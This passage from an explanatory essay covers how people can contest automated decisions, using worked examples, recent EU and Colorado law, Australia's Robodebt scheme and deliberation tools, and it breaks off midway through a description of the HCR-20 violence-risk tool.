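Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would justify reversing a decision. Justifying a reversal is harder than getting a review, and they argue that the usual explanations cannot do it. At best, they argue, such explanations reveal a mistake about someone similar to the person challenging the decision.

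For example, two applicants each have one child and no recorded illness. The one who earns $1,450 gets her debt cancelled, and the one who earns $1,455 is refused. If two people this similar should get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the cancellation rather than the refusal. Sometimes neither decision is wrong, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old because the law treats them differently.

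Two other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple weighted sum. If LIME indicated that a higher income improved Mara's chances, the model's estimates would probably be wrong for some cases close to hers, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors finds a set of facts that almost always determines the decision in similar cases. If those facts led to refusal even though Mara had a reason for cancellation that everyone agreed was sufficient, someone like her might be getting the wrong decision, though not necessarily Mara herself.

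Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong. Once Mara proves she earns $1,400, an agency that trusts its model has to accept the model's result for that income.

Disagreement between equally good models is another kind of evidence. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from, and could easily have ended up with a different model of the same overall accuracy. Suppose the agency trained ten such models on the same data, and seven would refuse Mara while three would cancel her debt. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least three of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the ten had at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong.

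This argument is a good reason to send Mara's file to a person, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The 30 per cent is the risk the agency took when it chose one model. If refusal is right, the agency's model was among the seven that got her case right. The argument also assumes that her data are accurate and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

The last kind of evidence concerns something the model left out. A professor who accuses a student of cheating will usually look at the student's handwritten notes and earlier drafts, even if the detection software never considered them. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence overruling when it would change the decision. They support its use with a theorem that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has more information.

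More information reduces the expected number of mistakes when wrongly refusing to cancel a debt and wrongly cancelling one are equally bad. When one error is worse, more information still reduces the expected harm, but the number of mistakes can rise. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 0.15 probability of deserving cancellation, and a wrong refusal does 4 units of harm while a wrong cancellation does 1. Refusing them all wrongs 30 people, for a total harm of 120. New evidence then divides the applicants into 100 with a probability of 0.25 and 100 with a probability of 0.05. The agency cancels the debts of the first group, 75 of them wrongly, and refuses the second group, wronging five people. It makes 80 mistakes instead of 30, but the total harm falls to 95. An agency that judged its appeals process by counting mistakes could therefore conclude that listening to applicants had made its decisions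 worse.

### Arguments with numbers

Some computer scientists want to make the calculation itself open to challenge by representing a decision as arguments for and against it. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study a version in which each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before counting the effects of other arguments. One argument can support or attack another, and each of these links has a weight from 0 to 1 that sets how much it matters.

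To find the strength of a claim, the program first multiplies the strength of each supporter and attacker by the weight of its link. If the results are s₁, s₂ and so on for supporters, and a₁, a₂ and so on for attackers, the balance between them is

E = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A side with no arguments counts as 1. If B is the base score of the claim, its final strength is B + (1 − B) × E when E is positive and B + B × E when E is negative. Good support therefore moves the claim's strength towards 1, and strong attacks move it towards 0. This is one of several formulas that Yin and colleagues use.

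Suppose the agency's claim is that it should cancel Mara's debt, with a base score of 0.5, and that it will cancel if the final strength is at least 0.5. One argument supports the claim: repayment would cause hardship (strength 0.6, weight 0.5). One attacks it: Mara should have noticed the overpayment (strength 0.8, weight 0.75). The support comes to 0.3 and the attack to 0.6, so

E = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.3) = −0.3,

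and the final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.35. The agency refuses.

Mara can respond by adding an argument based on a letter in which the agency told her that the payments were correct. The reviewer gives this argument a score of 0.75 and a weight of 1 as an attack on the argument that she should have noticed. The strength of that argument falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, which reduces its attack on the main claim to 0.15. E rises to 0.15 and the final strength to 0.575, so the agency cancels the debt.

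She could also argue that the agency gives too much weight to whether people notice overpayments, or that it should take account of its own three-year delay.

| Mara's challenge | E | Final strength | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.35 | Refuse |
| Adds the letter | 0.15 | 0.575 | Cancel |
| Gets the weight of the attack cut from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Cancel |
| Adds the delay (strength 0.8, weight 0.5) | −0.02 | 0.49 | Refuse |
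| Adds the delay with a weight of 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.56 | Cancel |

Writing these numbers down lets Mara dispute specific ones, as with the weights in reflective equilibrium. For example, she can ask why the delay has a weight of 0.5 rather than 0.75.

Yin and colleagues automate the search for new weights. Their program measures how much the final strength changes when it nudges each weight. In Mara's case, cutting the weight of the attack by 0.1 raises the final strength by 0.04, while raising the weight of hardship by 0.1 adds 0.03. The program adjusts all the weights in proportion to these effects and repeats this until the final strength is within 0.01 of the user's target. The researchers tested it on randomly generated networks of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 networks of each size. It always reached the target, taking less than 1.5 seconds on average.

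The paper uses only targets that some set of weights can reach, and it proves what the limits are. With Mara's original two arguments, the final strength can be anything from 0.1, if only the attack counts, to 0.8, if only the support does. Changing the weights alone can therefore produce either decision. This is harmless in film recommendations, the paper's main example, because people are entitled to their own tastes. In a benefits office, however, finding weights that favour Mara proves nothing. She has to give a reason for the change that would normally apply to other claimants as well.

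### Considerations that the designers left out

The write-off model does not include the agency's delay, so Mara cannot raise it by correcting her data or testing counterfactuals. She can add it to the argument network as a new argument, if the agency allows that. But a person has to decide how strong the argument is, and the outcome depends on that decision, as the last two rows of the table show.

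Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that unexpected facts are difficult to handle when a person challenges a decision. An agency rarely has a model of how such a fact should change its estimate, so the challenger has to explain why it matters and negotiate with the agency. This favours people who are articulate or have a lawyer, but it is still better than a system that cannot receive the fact at all.

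Their account is also limited because it defines a wrong decision by the decision-maker's own principles and deliberately sets aside challenges to those principles. It would not have covered Gary Quinlivan's challenge, which succeeded because a court found the agency's standard itself too narrow.

A proposal for artificial moral agents, meaning AI systems that claim to make moral decisions, does allow such challenges. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, lists five grounds:

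- **Ethical:** the decision violates a moral principle, whether about consequences, duties or good character.
- **Epistemological:** the system used false or irrelevant facts, or lacked facts that mattered.
- **Explainable:** the system cannot explain its decision.
- **Empirical:** the system had the right facts and principles, but the result went wrong in practice.
- **Evaluative:** people cannot give the system feedback, intervene or override it.

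The challenger also considers how far the harm spreads, from one person to the whole world, and what stage of development the system has reached. Mara could present the missing delay as an epistemological fault. If the agency replied that delay was irrelevant under its rules, she could object to the rules on ethical grounds.

The list is a useful reminder that a system can fail in different ways, but it does little to help decide who is right. Aijaz allows a challenge under any valid ethical theory. Mara might appeal to the agency's duty to act promptly, and the agency might answer that recovering the money does more good overall. The proposal gives no method for choosing between these arguments, and it leaves the challenger to rate how serious each fault is. Aijaz accepts that some cases have no clear ethical answer. She also warns that such systems may make millions of decisions before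 anyone contests them. She adds that a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a community rather than one person.

### Reasons and challenges in law

European law gives people a right to an explanation that they can use. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data (case C-203/22). A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation, might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how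 much the person may see.

The ruling helps someone in Mara's position, though a company might satisfy it with a counterfactual that doesn't reveal any error. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the General Data Protection Regulation already goes further. They read the Article 22 right to express a view as support for a right to submit new evidence, and the duty to minimise errors as support for telling people when equally good models disagree. The first inference is easier to accept than the second because the regulation does not mention alternative models.

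Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those for public benefits, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person made the final decision, but it does not itself require anyone to reconsider that decision. The right depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its main rules on those systems to December 2027, so people may get little use from it before then.

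In the United States, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions. An organisation that uses one to make an unfavourable decision must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person affected can then ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision.

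These rights have large gaps. People can correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so Mara could dispute her income but not the estimate of 0.13. Organisations have to offer human review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so someone who gets no explanation cannot sue for one under the Act.

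The draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August would make the explanations much more specific. A landlord who demanded a higher deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. An employer who inferred an applicant's social class from her address and previous jobs would have to tell her so. An organisation that could not explain how its system had influenced a decision would break the law.

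Even so, the August draft accepts "health condition information" as a sufficiently specific reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises Kerry Thornhill's comment on a later draft. Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, objected to such vague reasons. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute either figure or what counts as relevant. Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for records of what the reviewer actually considered. Both would matter to Mara, whose challenge would help her much less if the agency took the money from her wages in the meantime.

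The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would define when human review is meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable. According to *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the reviewer would need training and real authority to override the decision, and could not use automated decision technology in the review. The public could comment until at least 26 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules before the Act takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

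### Whether an appeal makes decisions seem fairer

People may still think a decision that went against them was fair if they had a proper chance to object. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them in a way that shows neutrality and respect and gives people a voice. Abiri argues that automated systems need a "credible second look" for the same reason. On this view, an accurate system can still lack legitimacy, because people also care about who has the right to decide and whether they can respond.

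In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) describes an online experiment on automated decisions in which participants found both the information they received and the procedure fairer when they had an explanation or a way to appeal. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In a later study that defined human involvement more broadly, participants did think it made decisions fairer. Their views also depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model it used and where the data came from.

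The two results on human involvement may be compatible. Applicants gain little from a person who supervises the system but never contacts them, whereas an appeal lets them act. Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest a decision depended heavily on help from officials and others, which supports Huang and Grote's argument for case workers.

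These studies are good evidence that appeals affect perceptions, but perceptions are a poor measure of whether appeals work. People might think better of an agency that offered polite, well-explained appeals even if those appeals almost never succeeded. Finding out whether appeals correct mistakes requires examining the decisions themselves.

### The people who never appeal

Suppose the write-off agency refuses 60,000 requests. Of the people it refuses, 3,000 appeal, and the agency reverses its decision for 1,200 of them, so 40 per cent of the refusals it reviewed were wrong. If the agency divided 1,200 by all 60,000 refusals and reported that only 2 per cent were wrong, it would be counting the 57,000 refusals it never reviewed as correct.

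Nobody has checked the other 57,000 decisions. If they contain errors at the same 40 per cent rate, 22,800 people wrongly owe money and have not complained, and appeals have corrected 5 per cent of all the wrong decisions. If the error rate is 5 per cent, 2,850 people are in that position, and appeals have corrected about 30 per cent of the wrong decisions.

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the lower rate more likely. But appealing takes time, confidence and some understanding of the system. Someone who is seriously ill may have an excellent case and never open the letter. The appeal figures cannot show which effect is larger.

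In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide publicly funded health cover to older and disabled Americans, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. If the refusals that nobody appealed against were wrong as often, insurers should have fully or partly reversed about 2.3 million more.

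Insurers reverse four-fifths of the refusals they reconsider, but the share of all refusals that were mistaken is probably lower, since doctors are likely to appeal when they expect to win. A reversal may also result from new medical records rather than a mistake in the original decision, and the figures do not separate decisions that software influenced from those that people made alone. Still, the reversal rate gives insurers good reason to examine some of the refusals they have not reconsidered.

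The write-off agency could estimate how many uncontested refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample of 400. At an hour each, this would take a quarter of one reviewer's year. If 20 of the 400 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5 per cent, give or take 2 percentage points. That would mean between 1,700 and 4,000 people had good grounds to challenge their refusal but never did.

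## How rules get changed after decisions go wrong

Suppose Mara wins her challenge because a reviewer accepts that the write-off agency should not collect a debt it did not mention for three years. The agency cancels her debt. The next morning, the model scores a man with the same history. The score still doesn't account for the delay, and the agency refuses to cancel his debt.

Mara's victory changed one entry in a database. Other people control the formula, the threshold and the definition of "warranted", which are kept elsewhere. Unlike a caseworker, who may start to decide differently after a tribunal has overturned her decisions twice, software repeats the same calculation until someone changes it.

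The agency in the last section refused 60,000 people. Of these, 3,000 appealed and 1,200 had their refusals reversed. Suppose 200 of those reversals concerned delay. If everyone who raises this ground wins, and people who have it appeal at the same rate as everyone else, then about 4,000 people had it and 3,800 of them still owe the money. Unless the rule changes, the agency will refuse about 4,000 more people with the same ground next year.

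### The feedback path

The agency needs a way to get the reasons for reversals to the people who can change the rule. This feedback path has five steps.

1. The reviewer or tribunal member who reverses a decision writes down the ground. "Reversed on appeal" tells nobody what went wrong.
2. An analyst groups the grounds and counts them. The analyst should not report to the manager responsible for the original decisions, who would prefer a short list.
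3. Lawyers, policy staff and technical staff work out whether the fault lies in the data, the model, the threshold or the purpose. They need access to all the relevant documents and a deadline for their answer.
4. Someone with authority over the faulty part changes it, or gives written reasons for leaving it alone. This person must also be able to suspend the rule while the others investigate.
5. The agency reopens the past cases that the old rule decided, which requires someone with a budget. At an hour each, the 3,800 delay cases would occupy more than two reviewers for a year.

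The agency's 1,200 reversals might divide like this.

| Ground of reversal | Number | Where the fault lies | Who must approve a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded income was out of date | 500 | Data | Head of records |
| The model gave illness too little weight | 300 | Model | Head of the technical team |
| Refusal did far more harm than the agency had assumed | 200 | Threshold | Senior officials |
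| The agency's own delay made recovery unfair | 200 | Purpose | The minister or parliament |

Staff can look for the fault by first correcting the data and running the model again. If the answer is now right, the fault was in the data. If it is still wrong, reviewers can decide a sample of cases with similar estimates. If the model's estimate is 0.13 but the reviewers find that 30 per cent of these people deserve cancellation, the fault is in the model. If the estimates are accurate but wrong refusals are unusually harmful, the agency should review the threshold. If the definition of "warranted" excludes a ground such as delay, the fault is in the purpose.

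A single reversal does not prove that anything needs to change. Even an accurate model will wrongly refuse 13 of every 100 people with Mara's estimate, and the agency accepted those errors when it chose the threshold. Its staff therefore have to look for patterns across reversals. They will be tempted to blame every pattern on bad data, because correcting a record is easier than admitting that the rule is unfair.

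### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when individual decisions are reversed but the rule behind them stays the same. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview, which is the source for most of this account.

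The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. For years, Human Services had compared the income people reported with what their employers told the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious differences a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

From 2015, the department instead relied on the tax figures unless the person could disprove them. It wrote to people, telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the annual total, the system divided the employer's figure evenly between the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

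Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Take a student who works for 13 fortnights at $1,000 each, then stops and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose, to keep the rates simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. Averaging gives:

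- income per fortnight: $13,000 / 26 = $500
- supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175
- supposed debt: 13 × $175 = $2,275

The department often added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the total to $2,502.50, although she owes nothing. The tax office's figure and hers were both correct. The error came from using an annual average as a stand-in for fortnightly income. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were particularly exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

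The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken staff 43 years at the old rate. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. Its staff used to review that many files in a year. The department expected to save money by keeping people away from staff, and deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. People had to account for income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

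Early trials had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The notices did not explain the calculation. Newspapers reported debt demands at Christmas and a young man's suicide. Holmes concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

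### Rulings that left the rule in place

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income.

People then began to win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the department's decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt. He reached the same conclusion four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal found averaging insufficient and 114 in which it accepted averaging. Holmes found that the decisions accepting it had not considered the relevant law.

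The department obeyed each ruling for the person who had won it, usually by looking for better evidence of their income, but it kept averaging income for everyone else. It also chose not to appeal. An appeal would have moved the case to a higher level of the tribunal and made the findings public. At the first level, hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so a claimant could not easily discover that hundreds of others had already won with the same argument.

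The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. But officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave him a false explanation of it. He reported that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

In 2018, after his time on the tribunal ended, Carney published an article against averaging. The article and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August, the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

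When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The department reversed one decision to protect the rule behind it. But it had also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled a second case, brought by a woman named Amato, and the court declared that averaging alone was not enough to prove a debt.

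On 19 November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### Where the path broke

The department recorded and grouped at least some of its defeats. In April and May 2017, the head of appeals sent the department's chief lawyer a document on the tribunal cases, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. By May the document included Carney's first ruling and a note that there were no grounds for an appeal. If the department could not show that the ruling was wrong, it should have asked whether the scheme was lawful.

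The process for changing the rules failed at diagnosis. The head of appeals told the robodebt Royal Commission she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Commissioner Catherine Holmes blamed a culture in which officials could not reflect critically on the basis of the scheme.

Divided authority made this worse. Human Services lost the cases, but Social Services was responsible for policy and for considering appeals. Human Services should have referred rulings that raised significant legal questions to Social Services, but until mid-2018 it mostly did not. But Social Services already had its own lawyers' advice from 2014, so better reporting might not have been enough. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had misled Social Services staff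 while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies identify tribunal decisions with wider implications and bring them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish important rulings on benefits. It also proposed making the rules of automated systems available to independent experts, and asked the government to consider having a body audit those systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

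Publication is probably the most useful of these changes, because it lets lawyers and charities count for themselves how often the government loses. Internal reporting works only if senior officials want to know about those losses. Australian law already required the head of Social Services to pay due regard to the tribunal's decisions, but this did not stop income averaging.

### Reopening old cases

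Individual rulings had more effect on another Australian calculation, called income apportionment. When a payslip did not match a benefit fortnight or show which days someone had worked, officials spread the pay evenly across two or more fortnights. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that officials used this method where the law did not allow it.

The tribunal sent some of these debts back for recalculation. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, then paused about 13,000 debt reviews while the agencies took legal advice, according to Ombudsman Iain Anderson in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*. A change in the law in December 2020 had already settled how to treat later income, so the problem was limited to earlier income.

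The correct calculation was not easy to determine. In 2026 the High Court considered the case of a former student whose payslips gave his weekly hours but not the days he had worked. Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* reports that the court dismissed his appeal. If officials cannot tell when someone earned the money, they must count it in the fortnight in which they are satisfied that the person received it.

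A fact sheet from the Department of Social Services (2026) describes one-off payments of up to $600 for people who had debts from employment income between September 2003 and December 2020, including those who have repaid them. The payment is a rough remedy, since apportionment made some debts too large and others too small. But it reaches people who never appealed and doesn't require them to find old payslips.

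### Challenging a rule together

A claimant usually sees only her own file, so she has little chance of proving that a rule is at fault. In *Ensemble Contestability*, Delacroix wants to encourage people to contest systems collectively and over time. Part of the proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *Challenging the algorithms that harm us*, is to show users what differently trained systems would have produced. Delacroix thinks this would help keep systems in health, justice and education open to challenge in the long term.

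The write-off agency could run one model that predicts what past reviewers would have done and another that predicts whether repayment would push someone into poverty. If the second would cancel 6,000 debts that the first would not, claimants' groups would have something specific to argue about. Individuals can also use disagreement between models to question decisions about their own cases, but Delacroix wants users to keep noticing that someone could have built the system differently. Comparing models would not reveal a gap in the data they share. Ten models trained only on annual incomes would all lack the fortnightly figures that Robodebt needed, so their agreement could be falsely reassuring.

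Delacroix also proposes data trusts, in which people pool their rights over their data and a trustee exercises those rights for them. A trust with 2,000 members could discover that the agency had refused everyone whose notice came late.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on contestable systems and draws out five features and six working practices. It suggests running decisions through a second system outside the agency's control and sending cases where the two disagree to a person. This would also create an independent record of every decision. It also suggests letting the system learn from users' corrections. This could improve the weight a model gives to illness but would not change the model's purpose.

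In a "contestability loop", disputes lead to changes in the system as well as in single decisions. The idea draws on agonistic pluralism, a political theory associated with Chantal Mouffe, which treats conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy that institutions should make room for. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) tested a diagram of the loops in five workshops with 18 practitioners, who used it to redesign existing public systems and produced ten concept designs. This is some evidence that designers can use the idea, but nobody in the study built a loop or measured whether one changed a rule.

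### Mapping a system from its public entry

Some governments publish algorithm registers, which list and describe the automated systems they use. In a study of one Dutch city, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use a register to find weaknesses in a system. They chose Avola, a program of written rules that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits.

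The researchers mapped the people, documents and procedures around Avola, based mainly on the register. Two city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations then marked what was missing. The researchers combined the six maps and analysed them with a method from industrial safety. In this method, the analyst picks a loss to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, and sets out who can control what and what information reaches them. The analyst then looks for ways a failure to act could lead to the loss.

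Avola could fail in much the same way as Robodebt. Each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the city does not track Avola's error rate. An internal assessment described errors as so marginal that "no number can be attached to it". Even if caseworkers handle each complaint well, nobody will ask the developer to correct a faulty rule unless someone looks at the complaints together. The register would not have revealed this problem, since it recorded only that the assessment existed.

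The researchers arrived at these scenarios by reasoning and found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Eight people took part in the study, none of them as benefit claimants. De Troya and colleagues chose organisations that already act for claimants, which is sensible when the material is technical. But the ombudsman's staff contributed least to the maps, and one objected that their work was about the human interest rather than the system. Claimants might have raised problems that did not fit on a map.

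### Deliberating about the rules themselves

Technical staff can correct an income record, but they have no special right to decide whether an agency's delay should cancel a debt. The public could discuss that question if someone could make sense of thousands of opinions.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that helps small groups find common ground. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that fair discussion can make political decisions legitimate. Each member writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a statement. The members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write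 a revised version.

The voting rule favours a statement that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose five people are deciding how to treat debts that an agency was slow to notice. Two rank cancelling the debts first, halving them second and collecting them in full third. Two have the opposite order. The fifth ranks halving first and cancelling second. Halving beats both cancelling and collecting by three votes to two, so it wins although only one person ranked it first.

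The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population. The preference is modest, especially since the mediators were ordinary participants and a skilled professional might have done better. The system also did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on a statement based on a false belief about how many claimants commit fraud.

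Harvard researchers had developed a related approach independently, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has since worked on summaries of large online conversations.

Other proposals would have the public write the principles that AI systems follow. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that when a company writes the principles, people still cannot see how the system reached a particular decision, and the principles do not come from the political community that has to live under them. Abiri proposes drafting a constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it in training every leading model in the country. The proposal is a thought experiment, and it assumes that training on written principles works as developers claim.

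In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model through Polis, an online tool for finding statements that different groups support. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles, and it showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on the company's own principles. The exercise showed that a company can train a model on principles written by the public, but Anthropic still designed the process and was free to ignore the outcome.

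### Whether a summary helps people deliberate

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that people should recognise themselves in a picture of public opinion, and that producing it should make them reflect on their views in light of other people's. An ordinary poll can achieve the first but not the second. They think few existing computational methods do much to encourage reflection either.

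They also argue that a public has no single will for a method to find, because the result always depends on how someone designed the question and combined the answers. In their view, a summary should therefore help people choose a direction but not bind anyone. They warn that officials might use summaries to justify decisions they have already made.

The Habermas Machine supports one important part of deliberation by letting its users object to the draft and see a new version. But they do not question one another directly, as people in a meeting can. Someone who supports halving the debts never has to explain to Mara why half is fair. Some researchers have gone further and proposed simulating citizens' assemblies with language models, which would replace deliberation because a simulated citizen cannot change a real citizen's mind.

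A summary of views can also leave out the most important argument. If the write-off agency asked a language model to summarise 3,000 appeal letters, the summary would probably cover out-of-date incomes and illness. It might omit an argument made in only six letters, even if one of them explained why the whole rule was unlawful. Carney's first ruling was a single document that mattered because of its reasoning, and an agency that counted opinions could have missed it. Summaries are useful for learning what many people think, but someone with legal and moral judgement should still read the unusual letters.

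### The case against frequent revision

People need to know the rules to plan. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller included constancy among the basic requirements of law in *The Morality of Law* (1964), because people cannot follow rules that keep changing. Frequent revision also treats similar people differently. If the agency lowers its threshold from 0.2 to 0.15 on 1 April, an applicant with an estimate of 0.17 gets her debt cancelled that day, while someone with an identical record was refused in March.

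An agency that changes its rules after every cluster of reversals will sometimes be reacting to chance. Two hundred delay reversals a year is about 17 a month, and the monthly count will vary even if nothing has changed. If the agency tracked six grounds that were each this common, at least one would reach 25 by chance in about one month in five. Each rule change may also introduce new mistakes, and staff have to learn the new rule.

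These are good reasons to revise on a timetable. The agency could review its thresholds once a year, announce changes in advance and wait for a pattern to persist before retraining the model. But they don't justify continuing to apply a rule that a tribunal has found unlawful. One well-reasoned ruling can be enough to suspend such a rule, even if few people have appealed, because the agency no longer needs statistical evidence of a problem.

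When an agency changes a rule, similar applicants can get different results depending on when they applied. Reopening old cases removes much of this inequality, because someone refused in March can then get the same result as someone who applied after the change. Leaving the old refusals in place preserves the inequality, and keeping the old rule treats applicants equally only by giving all of them the worse result. Reopening is harder to defend when the new rule is harsher. Someone whose debt the agency cancelled last year may have relied on that decision when signing a lease, so a stricter rule should normally apply only to new cases.

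Robodebt itself made the rules less predictable. People reported their income under one method of calculation, and the department later applied another to the same years and asked for the money back. A claimant who threw away her payslips after six months, as the website allowed, was relying on the old rules.

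## Checklists and case meetings that leave the decision to people

No agency's rules fit every case, and someone has to judge the cases that don't fit. Psychiatrists, probation officers and nurses had this problem long before AI, and they developed written procedures to help. Researchers have studied two of these procedures for years. One is structured professional judgement, which psychiatrists and psychologists use to assess the risk of violence. The other is moral case deliberation, in which care staff meet to discuss a moral question about a patient.

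### Two ways to assess the risk of violence

In actuarial scoring, a formula gives the conclusion. For example, American federal probation officers rate each person they supervise on 15 factors. The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 18, which sets the risk level: 0 to 5 is low, 6 to 9 is low to moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate, and 13 or more is high.

Structured professional judgement also fixes the factors a professional must consider, but leaves the conclusion to them. The best-known tool, the HCR-20, has ten factors about a person's history, five about recent problems and five about future ones. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven steps of the tool's current version. Suppose hospital staff are assessing Tom, a patient who has attacked two people.

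1. They gather information about him.
2. They mark each factor as present, partly present or absent. Tom has a major mental disorder, drinks heavily and has rarely held a job.
3. They rate how relevant each factor is to his violence. Both attacks happened when he was drunk and had stopped taking his medication, so drinking is highly relevant and unemployment is not.
4. They write an explanation of his violence that connects these facts.
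5. They describe how he might become violent again, perhaps after moving to a hostel where other residents drink.
6. They plan how to prevent this, for example by finding him a different home.
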